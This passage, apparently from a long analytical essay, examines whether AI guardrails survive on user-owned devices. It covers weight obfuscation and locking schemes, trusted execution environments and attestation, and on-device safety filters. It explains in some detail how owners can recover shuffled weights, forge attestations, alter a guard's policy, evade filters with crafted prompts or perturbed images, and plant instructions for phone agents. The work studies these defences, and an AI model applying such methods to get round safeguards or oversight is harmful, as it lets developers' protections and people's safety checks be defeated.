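Here π is the secret shuffle, and πᵀ reverses it. Earlier schemes had to return to the TEE at every locked layer to shuffle the input. Li and colleagues calculate that one of them, ShadowNet, would need 448 transfers to produce one token with an 8-billion-parameter model. With 128 tokens of context, this would move about 1.3 GB and take 1.3 seconds.

CoreGuard avoids most of these transfers by also shuffling the columns of the tables that produce each layer's output. That output is then in the right order for the next layer, so the TEE has to apply the shuffle only once, before the locked layers. The researchers report no loss of accuracy and claim "upper-bound security protection with negligible overhead". They assume an attacker who has plenty of labelled data and tries to fine-tune the locked model.

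Collapse did not test CoreGuard, but it did test an earlier shuffling scheme from *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, and the copies averaged 90.59%. CoreGuard also disguises the weights by shuffling them, which moves them around without changing them. If the developer started from a public model, an owner should be able to match the shuffled rows to the originals. The locked layers all use the same shuffle, so recovering it once would unlock them all. CoreGuard's security claim is therefore doubtful for fine-tuned versions of public models, but Collapse gives no reason to reject it for models without a public base.

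Another attack might work on those models too. A TEE that shuffles values has to prevent the owner from comparing its inputs with its outputs. To do this, TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard add random noise before shuffling. The fast chip multiplies the noisy values, and the TEE then subtracts the effect of the noise. If the noise is new each time, the TEE has to multiply it by the whole table to calculate that effect.

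In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured the delay on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model running on a server. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE prepared a few noise patterns in advance and mixed them in random proportions. They argue that designers have little choice but to take this shortcut.

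The shortcut breaks the protection. With ten prepared patterns, every mixture lies in the same ten dimensions, in a layer that handles 14,336 values. An owner who sends zeros into the TEE gets back only noise, and just over ten tries reveal all ten dimensions. The owner can then filter out the noise, send in a signal at one position at a time, and see where the shuffle moves it.

Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored the same as the original on a test of school mathematics and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

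Saini and colleagues simulated the protection rather than attacking a product. Their attack requires an owner who can send chosen values into the TEE. They tested it on TransLinkGuard and a system called Soter, but not on CoreGuard. CoreGuard's noise step is similar, so the attack would probably work on CoreGuard if its TEE reused noise in the same way.

Their work on Soter concerns tampering rather than theft. Soter's TEE checks whether the fast chip is calculating correctly by sending it test inputs whose answers the TEE already knows. These inputs are mixtures of ten fixed patterns, so the device's owner can learn to recognise them. The owner can then return correct answers to the tests and alter the chip's other results. Changing a model's intermediate values can change its behaviour, possibly including whether it refuses a request. A design that hides the weights but lets the owner alter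 the calculations may therefore fail to protect a guardrail, although the researchers did not try to remove one.

### Models that need a key

A developer can also ship a model that produces nonsense until the user supplies a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ADALOC, which sets a small group of influential weights to zero and uses their true values as the key. Without the key, accuracy on a test with 100 image categories fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing.

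Developers often fine-tune a model after release, which can accidentally undo a lock. In the same study, models locked by older methods reached accuracies of up to 87.01% without the key. ADALOC avoids this by having the developer limit all later changes to the weights in the key.

This kind of lock protects a model from someone who steals a locked copy. It does much less against a paying user, who has been given everything the model needs to run. Once the missing weights are restored in ordinary memory, the user can copy the whole model and pass it on. ADALOC leaves the storage and release of keys to trusted hardware, and describes a developer's control as "structurally fragile" once a working copy gets out.

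Giving each customer a different key does not necessarily protect the model. KeyObf, which Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme*, scales some of a model's layers and splits each correction into two factors. One factor ships with the model, and each customer receives the other in an encrypted file that only their key can open. But the factors in the file are the same for every customer, so any customer who published them would unlock the model for anyone with a copy. The scheme's designers assume that customers do not deliberately share their keys. In their test, a tool that inspects running models extracted 48.9% of the weights, whether or not the scheme used keys.

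Other locks depend on software that the device's owner may be able to change. The lock in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles the values just before a language model's output layer unless the user has the right key. In tests on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it worked as intended but reduced speed by about 40%. Khan acknowledges that the lock works only if nobody can bypass the scrambling code. A company can ensure this on its own server, but not on a laptop whose owner controls the software.

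A better way to stop a paying user from leaking the unlocked model is to avoid ever producing one. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the key into the AI accelerator, the chip that does the multiplication. The developer rearranges the weights in one block of the model so that they work only if the chip shuffles certain intermediate values according to its key. The system chooses values with an unusually large effect on the model's output, then spreads that effect evenly so that an attacker can't recover most of the performance by guessing a few parts of the key. The user can read and copy every weight in the file, but the copy does not work properly on a chip without the key. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the calculation.

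LLA works only if nobody can read the key from the chip or work it out from the model's answers. The researchers report that it withstood many attempts to work out the key from the answers. It also needs changes to the hardware, so a company that designs its own chips could adopt it more easily than an app developer. If many devices held the same key, extracting it from one of them would unlock the model for everybody.

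### What theory allows

The weaknesses in these schemes come from particular shortcuts, but even without those shortcuts, no method can completely hide every program without special hardware. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved this in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). They used a strict standard, under which someone who holds the obfuscated code should learn nothing from it that they could not learn by running the program and looking at its outputs.

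The proof uses two programs built to defeat any obfuscator. The first, a vault, returns a secret number when someone enters the right password, and zero otherwise. The second, a checker, takes a program as input, enters the password into it, and reports whether the secret number comes back. Someone who can only send inputs to the vault will almost certainly never guess the password, so they cannot tell the vault from a program that always returns zero. But someone who has the vault's code can give it to the checker and find out, however thoroughly the code is disguised, because the disguised vault must still return the secret number for the right password. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program that no method can obfuscate.

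The theorem rules out a universal method, so designers need a separate argument for neural networks. It does not show that obfuscating a language model must fail, because language models are very different from these specially built programs. So far, the evidence for the schemes above comes largely from tests against known attacks.

Cryptographers have also studied a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied mathematical assumptions, but the method was far too slow for practical use. Even perfect obfuscation would not stop the owner from copying and sharing the working program, but it would help protect guardrails by making the program hard to edit.

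Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a device could run a model whose weights stayed encrypted throughout. Song and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that this is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary calculation and leaves the model's architecture visible. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn the 11 tokens per second that PrismML reported on an iPhone into about one token every 90 seconds.

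Even with faster computers, the answer would come out encrypted, and in the standard arrangement the key that decrypts it can also decrypt the weights, so a device owner who has the key can read the model. If the developer keeps the key on a server, the device must send every answer there and can no longer work offline. A TEE could hold the key on the device, but the secrecy of the weights would then depend on that hardware again.

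## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hold the whole model instead of just a key or a correction. The device's owner then has no disguised weights to study, because the only copy outside the TEE is an encrypted file. Until recently this was too slow for language models on phones. The model's secrecy also depends entirely on how well the hardware resists attacks by whoever has the device.

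### What a TEE guarantees

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a summary of research on these systems, describes their aim as keeping data private and calculations correct even when an attacker controls all the ordinary software. To do this, the processor first sets some memory aside, and its circuits block ordinary software, including the kernel, from accessing it. The same rule has to apply to other chips that can read memory directly, or the device's owner could use one of them to copy the weights.

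Isolation would achieve little if the owner could put their own program inside the protected area. Secure boot prevents this because its signature checks also cover the TEE's operating system.

The TEE also has to keep the model secret while the device is off. In TZ-LLM, a prototype by Wang and colleagues, the model file sits in ordinary storage, encrypted with its own key. The device also stores that key, encrypted with a second key that the hardware reserves for the TEE. Only the TEE's operating system can decrypt the model's key, and it passes the key only to the program that runs the model. An owner who copies everything in storage therefore gets the model and its key only in encrypted form.

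Attestation lets a developer check remotely what software is running in a device's TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key. The developer's server verifies the signature and sends the key that decrypts the model only if the fingerprint matches an approved version. Anyone who steals the signing key can make an unprotected computer pass this check.

### Phones, servers and security chips

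Most phones have Arm TrustZone, the TEE that Wang and colleagues used. The processor switches between an ordinary state, which runs a full operating system such as Android, and a secure state, which runs a much smaller one. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure memory on such devices at only 10 to 32 MB, at most about a hundredth of what a 3-billion-parameter model needs at 8 bits per weight. TrustZone blocks unauthorized software from accessing this memory but does not encrypt it, so the data sits in the memory chips in readable form.

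On servers, Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. The industry calls this technology confidential computing. All three systems encrypt the memory they protect, which Intel (2026) calls "fundamental to Confidential Computing". A confidential GPU also protects the chip that does most of an AI model's calculations. Nvidia's H100 shipped with this feature in 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. These systems protect cloud customers from the company that runs the server. Wang and colleagues say that phones do not yet have the hardware to protect virtual machines this way.

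Developers cannot count on encrypted memory in ordinary PCs either. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* that a firmware update quietly removed the feature from some of AMD's consumer processors, and that AMD promised to restore it after users objected. This type of encryption protects against someone who probes the memory chips, but it doesn't stop a user with administrator rights, because the processor decrypts the data for any software allowed to read it.

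Many phones also have a small security chip, such as the Titan M2 in Google's Pixel phones. PCs have an equivalent, the Trusted Platform Module, which Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* describes as a safe store for encryption keys and digital certificates. Such a chip could protect a model's decryption key, but it is far too slow and has far too little memory to run the model. Once the chip releases the key, the weights are only as safe as the place where the device decrypts them.

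### Fitting a language model into a phone's TEE

At 8 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 8 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. The TEE therefore has to claim memory when the user makes a request and return it afterwards.

With a straightforward implementation on the researchers' test board, a cold start took 11.6 seconds before the model could begin processing the request. Starting the inference engine took 2.3 seconds. Allocating memory took up to 4.2 seconds, because TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks and the operating system had to move other programs' data out of the way. Decryption took 0.9 seconds, and reading the file from storage took most of the rest. The main processor then needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The board's neural processor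 (NPU), a chip built for AI calculations, was 12.5 times as fast at this, but TEEs normally can't access it.

TZ-LLM hides much of the loading time by taking advantage of the fact that a language model uses its layers in the same order every time. While the device calculates with the first layer, it fetches and decrypts the weights for the next ones. For each batch of weights:

1. The ordinary operating system finds free memory next to the block that the TEE already holds.
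2. It copies the encrypted weights from storage into that memory.
3. The TEE locks the memory so that ordinary software can no longer read it.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights there.

The readable weights therefore never appear in memory that the ordinary system can reach. After answering, the TEE can keep the first few layers loaded so the next request starts sooner. It returns memory starting from the last layer and working backwards, which keeps the remaining weights in one unbroken block. It also restores the inference engine from a saved snapshot instead of starting it from scratch.

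This works less well if the device can't predict which weights it will need. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, for example, selects experts for each request, but TZ-LLM would load all of them, including those the request didn't use.

Ordinary apps also need the NPU, for example to recognise objects in photos. The software that operates it, called a driver, has about 60,000 lines of code on this board. Putting all of it in the TEE would create many more places for security bugs, and restarting the driver at every handover would take 32 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues left most of the driver in the ordinary system and wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines for the TEE.

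The ordinary driver schedules protected jobs but can't read their contents. Before a protected job runs, the TEE cuts off the ordinary system's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. If it granted access earlier, an ordinary job that was still running could copy the weights. The TEE also numbers its jobs so that a hostile operating system can't repeat or reorder them.

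### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. Compared with an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage for every request, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

Compared with an unprotected app that keeps the whole model in memory, a harder baseline to match, the overhead on the first token was 2.5 to 3.7 times for a set of short chat prompts. It fell to between 8.1% and 21.2% for longer prompts, where the calculation takes long enough to hide the loading. Keeping more of the model in the TEE reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

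These overheads are small compared with the 112-fold slowdown that Xiong reported for language models running entirely in a TEE, although the two tests used different hardware. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's NPU driver code and concluded that their approach would work there too, but they have not built that version. Speed probably no longer rules out running a small language model in a phone's TEE.

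### When the attacker owns the device

Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM to resist an owner with root access, but not physical attacks on memory or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use.

Physical attacks matter because TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted. Someone who connected equipment to the memory chips while the model was running could read the weights without a key. They could also try a cold-boot attack, which relies on memory chips briefly keeping their contents after losing power. Wang and colleagues expect future Arm hardware to deal with this by encrypting memory. For now, the main difficulty for a phone's owner is reaching the memory, which phone makers solder in place and often stack on top of the processor.

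TZ-LLM also leaks some information through side channels. The ordinary system can see how much memory each table of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. This may reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights. Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of a side channel revealing a language model's weights on a user's device.

Software bugs inside the TEE are another risk, because the design trusts the TEE's operating system and the program that runs the model. In 2016 the security researcher Gal Beniamini used bugs in Qualcomm's TrustZone software to extract keys that protected the storage on Android phones. Manufacturers can fix such bugs with updates, but an owner who wants to exploit a bug has a reason not to install the update.

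Attacking the chip itself can be much harder. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how researchers used laser pulses to restore access to the protected side of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller with TrustZone and secure boot. They recovered a secret from the chip's permanent memory. The attack required destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

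That cost would deter almost any individual owner, but one successful attack could be enough to release a model, because all phones would decrypt the same weights even if their keys differed.

### Physical attacks on server enclaves

Most physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 target servers. In the four described below, researchers placed a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

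| Attack | Hardware it affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Observe encrypted memory and obtain attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extract keys and forge attestations |
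| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Interfere with protected virtual machines and, on TDX, read their memory and forge attestations |

The equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts the cost of WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the owner of a machine normally has.

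Chuang and colleagues blame a compromise Intel made to protect more memory. An earlier version of SGX, for PCs, could encrypt up to 512 MB. The server version handles up to 1 TB, but its encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted pattern. Someone watching the memory can gradually learn which patterns stand for which values. Large language models need far more than 512 MB, so they depend on the weaker encryption.

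With this method, the researchers extracted the key that an up-to-date Intel server used to certify its attestations. They could then sign false attestations that software was running in a TEE. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and made an unprotected chat program for language models appear protected.

The processor also does not check whether encrypted memory is up to date, and DDRop exploits this. The interposer keeps the memory from storing some new data, so the processor reads the old data as if it were current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed one brief visit to install the board and ran the rest of the attack through software. They say owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about it, but that is because the attack targets server technologies. It doesn't show whether a phone's TEE would resist an attack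 by the phone's owner.

Some attacks on server enclaves don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which malicious software on the host redirects the security processor's memory traffic, letting the attacker read and change protected memory or forge attestations. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied side channels in Intel's TDX, which arise because a protected virtual machine still shares hardware with the host. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel in encrypted memory.

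### How the chip makers replied

Intel (2025) said in response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when an attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities, but said a stronger mode on newer processors could help against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations.

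AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a fix, made as an extra precaution, for another attack that required physical access. AMD also issued firmware updates for a flaw in how SEV-SNP systems route memory traffic, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. But in its *TDXRay*, AMD said the side channels that Hornetz and colleagues studied were already known and out of scope.

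The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to chip makers excluding physical access, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The exclusion is easier to defend for a data centre with guards and locked server racks, where customers can choose an operator they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a secure location, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Neither response can protect a model on a phone, because the phone's owner has physical access to it.

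### What hidden weights leave unprotected

A TEE that works perfectly prevents the device's owner from fine-tuning the model or editing out its refusals, because both require access to the weights. But the owner can still enter any prompt, and a prompt that tricks the model into answering a harmful request works equally well whether or not the weights are secret.

The owner can still train an imitation on the model's answers and alter that imitation freely. But those answers provide little training material on subjects the original refuses to discuss.

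A filter that runs outside the TEE gets no protection from it. In TZ-LLM, an ordinary app passes the user's request to the protected program and receives the answer. If that app also checks for harmful content or adds safety instructions to each request, a device owner with root access can replace it with one that does neither.

To protect these guardrails, the developer would have to put them inside the TEE and make sure that no request or answer could bypass them. Two safety models with 300 million parameters each, the size Simon observed on a Mac, would need about 0.6 GB of additional memory at 8 bits per weight. The output filter would also have to check text before it left the TEE, which could delay an answer that would otherwise appear word by word.

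### Checking which model is running

Attestation can also control which models a device runs. In AttestLLM, the model runs in ordinary memory and the TEE checks it periodically. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for device makers who worry that a reseller might replace the installed model with an unauthorized one.

Before shipping the model, the device maker slightly adjusts the weights of every layer to add a watermark. The TEE stores some secret test inputs and the signature each layer should produce from them. After every 100 tokens the model generates, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and tests them. If a signature is wrong, the TEE resets the device.

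Checking only a few layers saves time, but an altered layer can escape. If someone has changed *t* of a model's *N* layers and each check covers *k* of them, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

*P* = [C(*N* − *t*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)]*ʳ*

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *N*. With 4 of 36 layers altered and 4 layers in each check, one check has a 61% chance of missing every altered layer. After ten checks, or 1,000 tokens, the chance that all of them miss falls to 0.7%. If only one layer is altered, that chance is 31%, so a small edit could go undetected through a short conversation. Zhang and colleagues also use a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to block the model if anyone modifies its memory while it runs.

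AttestLLM's checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model after adding the watermark, and every layer then failed the check. This suggests that AttestLLM could detect a model that someone had trained to stop refusing requests.

However, AttestLLM assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, so its protection does not extend to cases where the owner has root access. It also leaves the weights in ordinary memory, so it does not stop an owner from copying the model and altering it elsewhere. A device maker could prevent people from running altered models on its devices, but only by also deciding which other models they may run.

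### Keeping part of the service online

A developer who doesn't want to store the key permanently on the device can keep it on a server and release it only after a successful attestation. The device then has to go online at least once. If the TEE keeps the key after that, the model works offline indefinitely, but the developer can't withdraw the key from a device that never reconnects. A key that expires after a week would limit this problem, though it would also cut off an honest user who was offline for two weeks. If an attacker could forge the attestation, the server would send the key to an unprotected computer.

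The developer could instead send risky requests to a model on a server, where the developer can monitor use and close accounts. But the software that chooses between the local model and the server model runs on the device, and an owner with enough access could change it to keep every request local. This therefore works only for requests that the local model cannot answer well.

Sending requests to a server also gives up some of the privacy that on-device models offer. Companies can try to restore it with server TEEs, as Meta does for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that such a connection can pass attestation and still deliver the user's data to a compromised machine, because attestation confirms what software is running but not which machine is at the other end. Researchers led by Muhammad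 Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that TEEs don't resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging.

If the server's TEE kept requests secret from the provider, the provider's staff couldn't read them for signs of misuse, so any monitoring would have to happen inside the TEE. An offline device can't send the request to the server, so the developer has to choose between withholding an answer and letting the local model give one.

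## Filters outside the model

The argument that guardrails fail on user devices also depends on whether users can remove filters. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern AI systems while they run, describes filters as the main direct defence against users who try to misuse a model. On a user's device, filters run on hardware that the user controls, rather than on a server out of the user's reach.

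### How filters wrap a model

Apple's input filter checks the user's words, the app's instructions, and the model's calls to other software. If it flags any of these, the app gets an error instead of an answer, and the app's developer decides what to show the user.

Some requests look harmless but lead to harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about a pesticide's toxicity whose answer drifts, after several paragraphs, into how to make a poison. An output filter that waits for the finished answer can catch this, but chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so the user may have read the harmful part by then.

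HaloGuard, an open-weight filter with 0.8 billion parameters, instead estimates after every token how likely the answer so far is to be unsafe. It signals the app to stop if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold can catch a very short harmful answer, and requiring two estimates in a row at the lower one can catch a gradual drift without stopping the answer at every isolated spike.

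Such a filter can learn to judge the question and ignore the answer. In HaloGuard's first set of training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well this way. When the researchers gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They then trained it on another 106,043 answers designed to correct this and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Its average F1 score on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

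### Guards small enough for a phone

A phone has to run the filters as well as the main model, and the user waits for both. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) notes that current open guard models (language models trained to act as filters) have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor.

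In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe an early phone-sized guard that Meta released that year. They removed 4 of the original model's 16 layers, narrowed the others and stored the weights at 4 bits. A guard only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a harm category, so they also cut the model's output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20. They trained the model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters.

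The smaller guard model took up 440 MB and produced at least 30 tokens per second on a Motorola phone, after a delay of up to 2.5 seconds. In Meta's own English test, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless examples, compared with 4.0% for the larger guard model.

Phone and computer makers now build filters into their operating systems. Apple said in June 2026 that it uses separate guardrail models for different languages. Microsoft's *Content moderation* describes filters for the generative models in Windows. These filters are on by default and check prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Smaller classifiers can be much faster than Meta's early guard. One that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. Their small models matched the large guard they were trained to imitate when tested on adversarial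 text, but did not match it on a more straightforward test.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and found no significant link between a guard's size and the share of unsafe text it caught. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught the most at 84%, while a guard with 20 billion caught 25%. But a false alarm rate of about 46% on safe prompts can be calculated from Qwen Guard's reported results, and it caught only 47% of unsafe text when its "controversial" verdicts were not counted as unsafe. Even without tampering, a filter can therefore miss a lot of harmful text or block a lot of harmless text.

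### Skipping the filter

A filter on a user's device is an ordinary program, so the device's owner may be able to skip it or change its rules. Anyone who supplies the filter's input may also be able to alter that input so that the filter misjudges it.

With an open-weight model, skipping the filter takes no special skill. Meta released its compact guard alongside the Llama 3.2 language models, which run without it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that outside controls cannot constrain inputs and outputs when users have direct access to the model. If a developer bundles a filter with the model's software, users can delete that code, a method the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the ways to remove safeguards. Even without a filter, the model may still refuse some requests because of its refusal training.

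Whether the owner of a device can bypass a closed model's filters depends on how much access they have. Someone who only installs and uses apps can't skip Apple's filters, because the operating system applies them. Unless a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects both the model and its filters, an owner with root access can probably stop or replace the filters, and anyone who extracts a working copy of the model can run it without them.

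Apple's settings show that the filter is separate from the model. In a forum post titled *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, an app developer reports that a test version of iOS 27 blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump". Trump is a professional snooker player, and the filter may have reacted to his surname. When the developer switched to a looser setting that Apple provides for working with sensitive text, the same model produced a plain-text answer.

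Another developer, in the forum's *Foundation Models* section, complained that Apple's server model would not extract basic facts about sunken warships and had no such setting. Mistakes like these give people with harmless purposes a reason to want filters removed.

### Reading or changing the rules

Some filters store their rules as ordinary text. In August 2024 the software developer Simon Willison quoted instructions that appeared to belong to a safety filter for Apple's image generator. The instructions were for a language model to classify each request as safe or unsafe, and they listed 12 forbidden categories, including drugs, gore and weapons. Anyone who reads such a list can see what the filter doesn't check for, although reading it doesn't get a request past the filter.

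Newer guards often have rules that are easy to change, because different products need different rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents an open-weight guard with 3 billion parameters that takes its policy as a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returns a probability. The same weights can serve both a tool for security researchers and a mental-health app. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version converted for iOS 27 and macOS 27, takes the policy from a line of text in the app's code.

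On a server, only the provider can use that flexibility, but on a device, an owner who can edit the app could replace the guard's question with an irrelevant one. The guard would keep running but let everything through. Raising a numerical threshold far enough would have the same effect. Windows lets app developers adjust how strict its filters are, though Microsoft says the loosest level is not available. That limit applies to developers who use the official settings, and an owner who could alter the software behind those settings might get around it.

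### Altering what the filter sees

SafetyCore, Google's nudity detector, shows how someone can fool a filter without changing it. Google introduced it on Android in November 2024, and Google Messages uses it to blur explicit pictures and show a warning. In September 2025 Guyomard and colleagues, of the security company Skyld AI, published an attack on it. They recovered the classifier from a Pixel phone and made a converted copy, which they used to calculate how small changes to a picture would affect the classifier's scores.

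The calculation is closely related to the one used in training, which works out how to change each weight so that the model makes fewer mistakes. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and work out how to change each pixel so that the model makes a mistake.

A simplified classifier shows why this is so effective. Suppose it multiplies every number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero means "explicit". SafetyCore's classifier takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Let every weight be either 0.004 or −0.004, and let the attacker change each number by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to notice. If every change goes in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by:

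150,528 × 0.004 × 0.005 ≈ 3

That is enough to move a harmless picture from −1.5 to +1.5. If the attacker didn't know the weights and changed each number up or down at random, most changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.008. An attacker without the weights can still look for useful changes by trying many versions of a picture and seeing which ones the app blurs, but this is much slower. Real classifiers are more complicated than this one, but they are vulnerable for a similar reason.

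The researchers show three harmless pictures that they altered and Google Messages then blurred. They say the same method gets explicit pictures past the filter, but they left out examples for ethical reasons. They also conclude that an attacker can fully bypass the filter with any picture. Three examples without a success rate do not establish that, and ordinary image compression can remove part of the alteration. The pictures do show that alterations made using an approximate copy of a classifier can fool the original.

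Even if Google retrained the classifier to recognise those particular pictures, an attacker could calculate another small change with the same effect, because each picture contains so many numbers to adjust. Adversarial training, which includes many altered pictures in the training data, makes a classifier harder to fool but often reduces its performance on ordinary pictures. Updating the model may also stop old alterations from working, at least until someone recovers the new version and repeats the calculation.

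### Evading a filter and removing it

Text is harder to alter in this way because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, but carefully chosen wording can still get past a filter. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* (2026) reports that crafted prompts got past Apple's filters in 76 of 100 trials, and that Apple then strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

The RSAC researchers evaded the filters without access to the model's weights, and the filters kept running throughout. Evading a filter requires a working input for each request, and the provider can release an update that blocks the method for everyone. Once someone removes a filter, however, every later request goes unchecked, and the provider cannot restore the filter if that person runs their own copy of the model.

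Neither a successful evasion nor a fix for it therefore shows whether owners can remove a filter. Evasion matters most to people who have only ordinary access to a closed model. Someone running an open-weight model has little reason to use it against filters.

### Filters that protect the owner

A person who would rather not see unsolicited nude pictures has no reason to attack SafetyCore, so it hardly matters how easily they could remove it. Ease of removal matters much more for a filter meant to stop the owner from getting instructions for a weapon.

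A filter that protects a phone's owner can still have an adversary, such as the person sending the pictures. That person can't switch off the filter on someone else's phone, but they can study the copy on their own. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the same SafetyCore model, so a picture altered to fool the filter on one phone should fool it on the others. Keeping the weights secret would therefore help protect users who want the filter.

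Guards for AI agents that operate apps on a user's behalf face a similar threat. An advertisement on the screen might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to send money to a stranger. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard that compares each action with what the user authorised before the agent carries it out. Running the guard on the phone avoids sending screenshots of the user's messages, payments and medical records to a server.

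In a test of 110 tasks, the guard reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and increased the tasks the agent completed from 48 to 58. The 2-billion-parameter version took a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a recent phone chip. Owners have good reason to keep such a guard, though some might switch it off because of the delay.

A device's owner and its user may also want different things. A parent might turn on a filter for sexual content on a child's phone, and the child might want it off. The filter then has to withstand the child's attempts to disable it, but the parent can help by keeping control of the phone's settings. A developer trying to restrict the phone's owner cannot keep that control.

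## Refusals trained into the weights

A model may still refuse harmful requests after its filters are removed, because its developer trained it to. The case against guardrails on user devices therefore also depends on whether an owner can easily remove these refusals without making the model less capable. Most models have no protection against such modification and offer little resistance, though developers have tried to train some to withstand it.

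### What refusal training changes

Nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, its initial training on a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which rarely refuses requests. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples.
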